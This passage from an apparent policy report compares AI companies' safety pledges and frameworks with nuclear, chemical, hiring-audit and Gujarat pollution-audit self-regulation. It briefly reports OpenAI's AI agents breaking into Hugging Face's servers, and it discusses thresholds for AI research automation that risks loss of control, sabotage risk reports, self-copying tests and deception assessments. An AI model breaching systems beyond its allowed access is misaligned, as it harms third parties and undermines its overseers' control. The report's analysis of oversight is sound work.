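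This suggests that regulators should inspect everyone regularly and not rely on promises made under threat. INPO is consistent with this. Its founders certainly feared stricter rules, but its members have been under continuous federal inspection ever since, so they could not simply make a promise and wait for the threat to pass.

### Which of these conditions AI companies share

Frontier AI developers resemble nuclear operators in some ways and chemical companies in others:

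| Condition | Nuclear power | Chemicals | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| One accident hurts everyone | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Number of companies | 26 utilities | About 1,500 firms | A handful |
| Direct competition | Limited | Normal | Intense |
| Regulator that can revoke an operating licence | Yes | Not part of the scheme | No, in the United States |
| Public data on each company's harms | INPO grades are secret | Yes, for toxic emissions | Little |

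Trout expects a serious AI accident to damage the whole industry, as Three Mile Island damaged nuclear power, because the public is already pessimistic about AI and business customers find it hard to judge the risks of a particular system. This is plausible, but a shared reputation did not make Responsible Care work. When companies share a reputation, each wants the others to be careful but is also tempted to leave the work to them. King and Lenox note that a trade association can protect that reputation by changing how people see the industry rather than how it operates.

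The small number of developers is more encouraging. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, a national commission considered whether offshore drilling could have its own equivalent of INPO. One complication was that nuclear power had only 66 sites and 26 owners, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety*. There are even fewer frontier AI developers. But INPO's founders included everyone who could cause an accident at an American nuclear plant, whereas an American association of AI developers would leave out foreign ones, such as France's Mistral.

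Each additional developer raises the risk that someone releases a dangerous model, even if all of them mean well. Suppose that a model is dangerous, and that each developer able to build it independently has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe to release. With five developers, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. With ten, it is about 40%. Philosophers call this the *unilateralist's curse*, and Trout uses it to argue that developers need to share information and police each other.

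AI differs from nuclear power most in how much its companies compete. Regulation limited competition between nuclear utilities, so an operator that lent an engineer to another plant had little to lose. An AI developer that let a rival's engineers inspect its laboratory might give away the methods that keep it ahead. Trout thinks competition does help with frequent failures, such as chatbots making things up, because customers notice them and may leave. It does much less for rare catastrophes, because customers can't see the benefit of a year spent preventing something that probably wouldn't have happened anyway.

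AI also lacks a regulator like the NRC, which is a serious gap. No AI developer in the United States needs an operating licence that a safety agency could take away. If an AI industry body found that a member was ignoring its warnings, it could tell the press or expel the company, but neither would stop the company's work. Trout sees the beginnings of a body like INPO in the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, but thinks it has "a very long way to go".

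Outsiders would also struggle to repeat King and Lenox's test on AI companies' own pledges. AI has no equivalent of the Toxic Release Inventory, and dangerous behaviour by a model is harder to measure than chemical releases. King and Lenox warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. Without comparable data, an ineffective AI programme could last much longer than Responsible Care did in its original form.

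### Whether law or insurance could supply the rest

Legislators could create some of the conditions that AI lacks, for instance by setting up a regulator with power over releases. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of how scholars use the comparison, describes a proposal to borrow the nuclear principle of "affirmative safety". Developers would bear the burden of proving that certain risks were below a set threshold. The review calls this area of research quite optimistic. Measuring the risk would be difficult, though, and nuclear engineers have had decades of practice with machines that change much more slowly than AI systems.

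Trout proposes that the law require the few major developers to insure themselves against catastrophic accidents, ideally through one specialised mutual that they owned together. One developer's accident would then cost all of them money, so each would have a reason to care about the others' precautions. The mutual could inspect its members, charge careless ones more and pay for safety research that no single company wants to fund alone. The mandate would also carry government approval, which could protect cooperation on safety from antitrust law. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though it did not fund the paper.

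Trout thinks a broad mandate for small insurance policies, with limits of around $100 million, would do little about catastrophes. The largest companies would insure themselves through subsidiaries, so he would bar them from doing that.

The operators of Three Mile Island had liability cover from American Nuclear Insurers, an investor-owned company, but this did not prevent the accident. In 1975 Congress had also made nuclear operators share the cost of any accident too large for ordinary insurance, yet the operators did not set up a mutual or an effective self-regulatory body until after Three Mile Island. Trout attributes this to the timing of payments, since the law made operators pay only after a disaster, whereas a mutual charges premiums from the start. He also argues that mutuals are better than investor-owned insurers at preventing losses, and most of the successes he cites involve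 mutuals. Still, the nuclear case shows that legally requiring companies to share the cost of accidents may have little effect until they have seen what an accident costs.

The sums may also be too small to worry the richest developers. Trout estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for one company, and admits that even having to hold that much in cash would probably not change how the heads of OpenAI and xAI behave. An insurer could still have influence by inspecting developers and refusing to cover the reckless ones. If developers could not legally operate without insurance, being refused cover would be a bit like losing a licence. But this works only if a government enforces the requirement, so the insurer would depend on hard law just as INPO depends on the NRC. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) accepted that insurance could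 not fully replace regulation.

A single insurer covering the whole industry could also have reasons to keep standards low. Where a company pays only if it was negligent, courts often compare its conduct with the rest of the industry's, so the insurer might save money if nobody raised the standard. Trout prefers *strict liability*, under which a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, because the insurer can then save money only by preventing harm.

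Neither a regulator nor an insurer would end the race between developers. The members of a mutual elect its board, and Trout sees an advantage in letting rivals vote on each other's conduct. But they could also agree to be lenient with one another, or set conditions that a new competitor could not meet. INPO's members had less reason to do either, because they were not competing for the same customers.

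## AI companies' own pledges and safety frameworks

Self-regulation in the AI industry consists mostly of promises that companies have made to governments since 2023, the safety frameworks they have published, and whatever outside testing each company allows. The industry has no body that inspects companies the way INPO inspects nuclear operators.

### How a safety framework works

In a safety framework, a developer promises to put stronger safeguards in place before going further if a model turns out to have a certain dangerous ability. Developers call such an ability a *capability threshold*. Examples include helping someone make a biological weapon and automating AI research. The developer tests new models against each threshold and uses the results to decide which safeguards a model needs.

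Anthropic published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In its public log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) describes the safeguards it was planning in October 2024 for models that crossed certain thresholds. To prevent misuse, it would vet customers who needed looser restrictions, scan requests and answers in real time, check conversations afterwards, and quickly block new ways around these defences. To prevent theft, more than one person would have to approve access to the model's *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without its developer's safeguards.

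This kind of pledge is a conditional precaution that takes effect when a model's capabilities reach a set threshold, so no one has to be harmed first. A developer whose models stay below the threshold pays only for the tests, which makes the pledge much easier to accept than a ban.

The promise fails, though, if the test misses the ability. Suppose a model can complete a dangerous step in one attempt out of five. A tester who lets it try once will usually see it fail. Someone who lets it try ten times, and can recognise a good answer, has about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of getting at least one. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, including keeping the best of several attempts.

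The same review found other lapses. One round of tests finished three days after a three-month deadline, and in one area the staff had not designed the tests to show the safety margin that the policy required. Anthropic judged the risk to be minimal in every case. It deserves some credit for disclosing the lapses, since outsiders could hardly have discovered them, but it was also the only judge of how much they mattered. One of its remedies was to relax the rule it had broken by extending the deadline to six months, which it said would avoid rushed, lower-quality testing.

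Anthropic also decides for itself whether a model has crossed a threshold. Since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who choose some of the company's directors, has had the power to request an outside review of the company's risk reports, and the reviewers need its approval. These powers do not allow it to overrule the company's decision.

The company can also rewrite the document. According to Anthropic, version 3.4 took effect in July 2026, the ninth version in less than three years and the fifth in 2026. Some changes add checks, such as the trustees' new powers, while others remove them. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed one of its security standards so that it no longer had to cover sophisticated insiders. Previously, the standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's control. Anthropic called this a minor revision, but knowledgeable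 employees are among the people more likely to steal a model.

### One threshold, from 2025 to 2026

Anthropic has changed its threshold for AI research and development several times as its models have approached it. The worry is that AI systems able to do this research could speed up development so much that people would lose control of it.

In March 2025 Anthropic split its AI R&D threshold into two levels. A model would reach the lower one, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate entry-level AI research, and the higher one if it could dramatically accelerate the improvement of AI models. Once a model crossed AI R&D-4, Anthropic would have to set out the most pressing ways a model with the wrong goals could do harm, and explain how it had dealt with them.

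On 10 February 2026 Anthropic determined that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold. It added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it liked. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for any model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. A strict precautionary approach would treat the threshold as crossed until the developer could rule it out. Anthropic did not go that far, but it did some of the work that a crossing would have required.

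Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the whole policy. Version 3.0 described the threshold as AI that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year. Readers noticed that this was ambiguous, and in April Anthropic specified that it meant doubling the overall rate at which AI capabilities advance, not doubling researchers' productivity.

The difference can be large. Suppose capabilities advance by ten units a year, five from extra computing power and five from researchers' ideas. If AI doubles what the researchers produce, progress rises to fifteen units, well short of twenty. A company could therefore double its researchers' productivity and still be below the threshold.

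Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the AI R&D threshold among those the company had updated since its previous report. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that by November, researchers in the field were concerned by a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own model development. The study came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. Clarifying a vague threshold is sensible, and Anthropic published each change, but it was revising a threshold that its own models were approaching.

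### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

The first major joint pledges came before any of these frameworks. In July 2023 the White House secured voluntary commitments from seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic. Eight more signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, summarise the eight commitments, under which companies would:

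- attack their own models to find weaknesses, and have outsiders do so too (*red-teaming*);
- share information about dangers with governments and each other;
- protect unreleased model weights;
- reward outsiders who report flaws;
- help people recognise AI-generated sound and images;
- publish what their models can and cannot do;
- do research on risks to society;
- use AI to help with major problems such as disease and climate change.

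The pledges were to last until regulation covered the same issues. The July text applied only to models more powerful than any the industry then had, so a company could sign it and have no obligations until it built such a model. The September text applied to any model more powerful than the company's own best.

A year after the first pledges, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* found that most companies technically met most commitments but often did so weakly. Google, Microsoft and Meta paid outsiders for reporting flaws, but they excluded ways of tricking a model into helping with misuse. Because the commitment was so vague, the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman thought that even such a narrow scheme arguably complied. The text did explicitly mention testing whether a model could copy itself, which Microsoft and Meta did not appear to do. Meta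 replied that it tested for autonomous hacking, which could be a first step towards self-copying. (The reporter disclosed that their partner worked at Google DeepMind.)

In May 2024, around an international AI summit in Seoul, companies promised to write safety frameworks that set thresholds at which they would act to reduce a risk. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. This is more demanding than a promise to test, because a company can run a test without acting on the result. But each company could still choose its own thresholds, and no US law required it to keep to them.

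### Scoring the White House pledges

Wang and colleagues examined whether the companies had kept their eight commitments to the White House. They broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the original wording, and applied them to all 16 companies, for a total of 480 decisions. Two researchers made each decision independently, agreed on 363 (about 76%), and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues. A company got a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described.

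The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple scored lowest with 13%, though it had the least time. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' association, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. Membership may have helped, but the members are also large developers with more models to write about, and most of them signed first.

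The companies did best on what was cheap or useful to them:

| What the company's documents had to show | Companies, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| It reports what its models can do | 16 |
| It reports inappropriate uses | 15 |
| It shares information with other companies | 9 |
| It red-teams for all the risks named in the pledge | 2 |
| It shares non-public information with the government | 2 |
| It gives its trust and safety team real authority or resources | 2 |
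| It has a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| It helps citizens understand the technology | 0 |

Every company advertises its models' abilities, so the White House probably had little to do with the 16 points in the top row. The 92% average for marking AI-generated content is also misleading, because half of the companies made no audio or image models and so met most of that commitment without doing anything. The other eight averaged 84%.

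The companies scored worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero. The best, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, each showed evidence for two of the three indicators. The low scores may partly reflect secrecy, since publishing security details can help attackers, and some of the companies hardly develop models of their own. However, each indicator was met by at least one company, so some disclosure is possible.

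All these figures measure what companies published, which may differ from what they did. Only one of the eight commitments required them to publish anything, so a company could keep its promises without reporting it and score badly. Scores could also be too high, because the researchers gave credit for any reasonable step. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection groups, even though encryption on its platforms hides abuse from investigators. Transformer had reported that OpenAI's reward scheme excluded flaws in its models, but OpenAI got full marks for that commitment. Either it had widened the scheme by the end of 2024 or the scoring was generous.

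The scores also can't show whether the pledges changed anything, because they cover a single point in time and have no comparison group like King and Lenox's. Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges specify what would count as evidence of success, differ according to what each company does, and require each company to report publicly, within about six months, what it has changed because of the pledge. Companies could do all of this without a law, but a company that had changed little would have no reason to agree to it.

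### The ratings of 2026

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gives more recent grades, based on an outside expert panel's assessment of nine companies. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports their scores as 2.66, 2.28 and 2.01, on a scale where an A is worth 4 points and an F is worth 0. The American company xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral failed.

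When the Future of Life Institute graded nine AI companies, the best grade for safety frameworks was a B−, and two companies got an F. On existential safety, which concerns extreme risks from future systems, no company scored above a D+, and six failed. So a company may have a fairly good procedure for today's models without a convincing plan for much more powerful ones.

Rankings in the Future of Life Institute's index can shift quickly. Meta climbed from sixth to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Mistral came last even though it is based in the European Union, which has the broadest AI law. The index grades safety practices, not legal compliance, so Mistral's rank does not show that it broke the law or that the law is failing. The institute's mission is to reduce large-scale risks from technology, and another organisation might have measured different things. eWeek points out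 that the index does not show how safely a particular product behaves.

Wang and colleagues' percentages and the institute's grades use different scales, so comparing them can't show whether the industry as a whole improved after 2024. However, the index's reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Three of those four companies had the highest overall grades.

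### When a promise becomes costly

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic's original policy committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of danger. This was the most demanding kind of promise, and version 3.0 of the policy dropped it in February 2026.

Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who questioned whether it made sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". If only the careful developer stops, customers move to less careful ones, which build the dangerous model anyway. A board member also preferred responding flexibly to risks over binding the company in advance. Anthropic (2026) presented the new version of its framework as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions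 more transparent and accountable.

Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider any AI company's safety promises worthless. This criticism has merit, because Anthropic also had competitors in 2023, and a promise to pause is of little use if it lasts only until pausing would be expensive. However, the policy was always voluntary and Anthropic had already revised it several times, so nobody could safely have relied on it as they would on a law.

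The promise had some effect before Anthropic dropped it. GovAI credits frameworks of this kind with laying a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union. Once a law copies a company's rule, the company cannot abandon that rule as easily.

In place of the pause, Anthropic promised to publish reports on the risks of its deployed models and a "roadmap" of safety goals. One goal was to develop an internal method for finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons safeguards that worked at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward scheme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company achieved this in October, almost three months early. This goal had a testable standard and a deadline, and the company had admitted beforehand that it might fail. Two other goals that it marked as achieved in April were easier to meet,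 because they involved launching some research projects and completing an internal report. The new arrangement gives the public more to read and check, but it also gives Anthropic more freedom to continue when a risk remains.

After readers asked for clarity, Anthropic added that it was still free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Every company is free to do so, but a commitment to pause is valuable because it removes the option of continuing.

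A company's pledges can also take its competitors into account. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix of "Commitments Related to Competitors". In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

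Clauses that let a company relax its safeguards after a rival's careless release become riskier as the number of developers grows, as with the unilateralist's curse. One such release would let every company with this kind of clause relax its safeguards, so the most careless developer would determine the standard for the rest. The argument for these clauses is that companies are more likely to keep promises that don't put them at a serious disadvantage, because a board may never carry out a pause that would lose the market to a rival.

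A rule that bound every developer would remove the excuse that none can slow down alone. According to Semafor, the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no company could do so without action from regulators. Anthropic's chief executive returned to the subject in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), where he writes that the danger depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back, and proposes principles for legislation. Anthropic may have an interest in how strict such a law is, but its argument that one company cannot bear the cost alone is the same one that led it to drop its commitment to pause.

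### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators can check a company's promises only if its staff are willing to talk to them. In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had helped OpenAI investigate a break-in by its AI agents into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate independently.

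When the news broke on 1 October, OpenAI accused the three researchers of breaking company policy by mishandling sensitive information. Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) reports that the company later described a pattern of misconduct with several violations, but gave no details and did not link the dismissals to METR. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that the decision was "not about safety concerns or speaking out". CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* reports that the company called its investigation thorough and its policies clear.

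The researchers dispute this. Korbak said publicly that OpenAI gave him a reason for his dismissal only verbally, and that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he said. Korbak, Wang and Balesni maintain in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, that the company was still developing its policies for the investigation while Korbak was trying to follow them. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems' reasoning open to monitoring. According to the letter, he checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

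OpenAI gave Jasmine Wang a different reason, which was that she had accessed an executive's email. According to the letter, she had received that access for recruiting and had asked the IT staff to remove it, but they had not. When she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she told the executive within minutes. All three deny leaking information about a new model to the press.

Outsiders can't confirm either account. OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish without exposing confidential information, and the researchers naturally describe their own conduct favourably. Both sides could be partly right, since someone can break an information rule while doing useful safety work. But the uncertainty makes monitoring harder, because if employees don't know which conversations with an evaluator could get them fired, many will say less, whatever the real reason for the dismissals. Korbak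 and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside organisations.

They also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its work with METR or narrow evaluators' access. On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised independent evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot that continued its work with METR and included three other outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. OpenAI also set rules for conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a plan for Transluce staff to spend six weeks on site assessing how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception.

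The assessors have much narrower access than an employee. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to staff and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation. That would discourage employees who had something awkward to report. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

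Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilot and considers the partners credible, but concludes that the pilot does not meet Altman's pledge. He notes that OpenAI presented it as fulfilling its commitments under the White House's 2026 accord and did not mention the earlier promise. There is no public evidence that the dismissals caused the narrower terms, which may have come from ordinary security concerns. No outsider could hold OpenAI to the original offer, because Altman had made it in a social media post.

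## Paid auditors: New York City's hiring law and an experiment in India

OpenAI chose the outside organisations that now assess it, and it set the terms of their access. A law can require an outside audit, but such laws usually still let the company choose and pay the auditor. New York City has required audits of this kind for some AI hiring tools since 2023, and few employers have published one. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested what happens to pollution audits when factories no longer choose or pay their auditors.

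### What Local Law 144 requires

New York's Local Law 144 applies to some of the software that employers use to screen job applicants or assess staff for promotion. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. An employer that uses a covered tool must hire an independent auditor every year to check it for bias by sex, race and ethnicity, and then post the results on its website. The employer must also tell candidates about the tool. Candidates can ask for a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one unless another law, such as one on disability, requires it.

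Auditors count as independent if they have no financial stake in the employer or in the result. This excludes auditors who own shares in the employer, but not those who hope to be rehired next year.

The main measure in the audit is the *impact ratio*. The auditor works out what share of each group the tool selects, and divides it by the share for the group selected most often. Suppose a tool screens 200 men and 150 women, and passes 80 of the men and 45 of the women:

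selection rate for men = 80 / 200 = 0.40

selection rate for women = 45 / 150 = 0.30

impact ratio for women = 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75

Under the *four-fifths rule*, a rule of thumb in US discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 is a reason to investigate. Here the tool would have reached 0.8 by passing three more women. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking that law, though other discrimination laws still apply.

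*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules mostly leave auditors to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An audit can leave out data from certain periods if it discloses this. It can also omit any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, because small samples can mislead. In the audits that Wright and colleagues found, employers had left out 20% of the impact ratios for this reason, and most of the missing ones concerned indigenous groups.

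Auditors also have trouble getting access to the tools, because most employers rent them. The law binds the employer and not the vendor, and usually neither the employer nor its auditor can see the vendor's training data or the inner workings of the model. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) lists the reliability of the data among the law's problems. Both researchers work for Eticas, an auditing firm that built software for these audits, so they have no obvious reason to disparage the law.

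### Why a missing audit proves nothing

The employer decides whether the law applies. Under the city's rules, the law applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a human's.

Two employers could rent the same tool and give its score 40% of the weight in their decisions. If the first gives 30% each to an interview and a work sample, it needs an audit. If the second gives 45% to the interview and 15% to the work sample, it doesn't need one. Applicants can't see these weights, and the law offers no formal way to challenge the employer's assessment of them.

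In autumn 2023, a few months after the law took effect, Wright and colleagues had 155 students at Cornell University look for audits as a job seeker might. For each employer, the students spent up to half an hour searching its website and its pages on two job sites. Across 391 employers, the researchers confirmed 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

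The sample came mainly from employers that had hired Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about shops or warehouses. It also included employers that the researchers had found in an earlier search for audits, which probably raised the count. But the students did not apply for any jobs, so they would have missed notices that employers sent only to applicants.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. An employer with no visible audit may not use a covered tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the rules, or may never have heard of them. It may also still be looking for an auditor, be hiding an audit, or have posted one where it is hard to find. Wright and colleagues use the term *null compliance* for this situation, in which outsiders cannot tell whether a missing audit is lawful. When they emailed the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the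 law did not apply to them. One employer said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York.

The published audits reported suspiciously good results, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8, the threshold set by the four-fifths rule. Yet auditors told researchers in a companion study that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fail that rule. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 in two areas, though it may have done so because it had stopped using the tool in New York.

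An employer can save money by hiding a bad audit. The fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for one continuing violation. A discrimination case could cost far more, and the published audit would be evidence in it. No federal body had offered a safe harbour to employers that published their results. The law therefore gave employers with biased tools a reason not to publish their audits, which are the ones the public most needs to see.

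### How the city enforced it

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's financial watchdog, published a review that called the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 ineffective. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department had found one problem when it checked the published audits of 32 companies, but the Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems.

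The department relied mainly on complaints. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a vendor's blog post, reports that the department received two complaints in two years and that only 3 of the Comptroller's 12 test calls to the city's hotline reached the department, though 12 calls is a small sample. Even a perfect hotline would have produced few complaints, because rejected applicants seldom know that a tool scored their application, let alone how much the score counted.

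Cunningham and Witt (2026), in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, add that the department knew it had little technical expertise and had arranged for help from the city's technology office, but did not use that help consistently. The department therefore caused part of its own shortage of monitoring capacity.

The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. According to DLA Piper, these include better routing of complaints, staff training, written procedures and, where appropriate, interviews and demonstrations of the tools. Interviews and demonstrations could help most, because they might reveal how an employer uses a score in practice. In August 2026 Cunningham and Witt were still discussing what would follow "if" the department carried out the recommendations. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study and a published report on how algorithmic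 tools affect employees.

Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, a minimum standard that New York's law lacks. A Connecticut law that takes effect in October 2027 borrows from New York's but requires detailed notices instead of audits. It also lets courts consider an employer's efforts to test for bias when judging discrimination claims. This gives employers some reason to test, whereas employers in New York have little to gain from an honest audit and could be hurt by it.

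### The Gujarat experiment

New York's evidence can't show whether auditors shade their results to please clients, because nobody repeated the audits. In Gujarat, researchers did.

Since 1996, factories there with a high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly audit by a certified outside auditor. Auditors needed technical qualifications and fresh certification every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years running, and could lose their certification for false reports. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the area, cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors probably weren't taking all the measurements.

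Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system. They took 473 plants and randomly placed about half of them under new rules for two years:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
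3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later.
4. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old rules, without warning those auditors. This gave the researchers two measurements of the same pollutants at the same plants, one from the auditor and one from somebody with no reason to please the plant. The table shows the approximate share of readings within the legal limit, worked out from their estimates:

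| Plants | According to auditors | According to re-checks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
| New rules | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Under the old rules, the falsification was fairly careful. For airborne particles, 73% of the auditors' readings fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, which made plants look compliant but not suspiciously clean. Only 19% of the re-checks fell in that range, and 59% were over the limit.

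Some firms audited plants under both sets of rules at the same time. They reported higher pollution at the plants that had not hired them, which suggests that the rules mattered more than the honesty of particular auditors.

Pollution fell as well, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules account for part of this difference, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the most extreme readings. The drop was mostly in water pollution and came from the worst polluters, while the share of readings within the limit barely changed. The worst polluters probably responded most because accurate audits exposed them to severe penalties. The regulator ordered or threatened closure, or cut off utilities, in over 70% of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than one and a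 half times the limit.

The researchers tested the four changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. But auditors reported sharply higher pollution when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay helped. The experiment lasted only two years, and over a longer period the colleges might have started colluding with the auditors. Duflo and colleagues estimate the cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300, but call these numbers far from definitive.

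The new rules improved the auditors but did not get more plants to submit audits. Around 30% failed to submit one in a typical year under either system, and some of them claimed that the requirement did not apply to them. Gujarat therefore also had a version of New York's missing-audit problem.

Gujarat's results are also relevant to Hadfield and Clark's proposal for licensed private regulators that companies choose and pay. Gujarat licensed its auditors and could revoke their licences, yet false reports were common until somebody repeated the measurements and the plants stopped paying the auditors. Hadfield and Clark's scheme would probably depend just as heavily on government checks of the regulators' work.

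### What audits of frontier AI could copy

AI companies will soon face the same choices, since several have promised under the White House's 2026 accord to hire outside auditors and some California bills contain audit clauses. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors use confidential information to check a developer's safety and security claims. They would examine the whole company, including how it uses models internally and makes safety decisions. Many of the paper's authors work for organisations that test AI or would benefit from more auditing, though they are frank about the weaknesses of current practice.

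Under a law on frontier models, it should be easier than in New York to tell who owes an audit, because the law can define its scope by computing power or revenue instead of by how a company uses the output. An auditor could also send its full report directly to the regulator, as Gujarat's auditors do, so that a company could not hide a bad one. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to the company's board and in some cases to regulators, and giving the public a summary that the auditor has confirmed is fair.

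Payment from a central fund looks like the easiest part of the Gujarat system to copy. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of testing organisations founded in December 2025, has a standard that forbids tying an evaluator's pay to its findings. Brundage and colleagues think this rule is necessary but not enough, because an auditor may still soften a report to win the next contract or keep its access to future models. They suggest that insurers, a fund run by a regulator, business customers or an industry-wide levy could pay instead. They don't recommend one over the others, because there is little evidence about which works best, but they wanted progress on alternatives by the end of 2026.

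The small number of developers makes this more urgent. In other fields, an auditor's independence comes into question when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. An auditor paid equally by each client would need at least seven clients to stay below 15%, and there may not be seven frontier developers willing to hire it. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI might need a higher limit or that auditors could take on other kinds of work. A central fund would avoid the problem, because no developer would be the auditor's customer.

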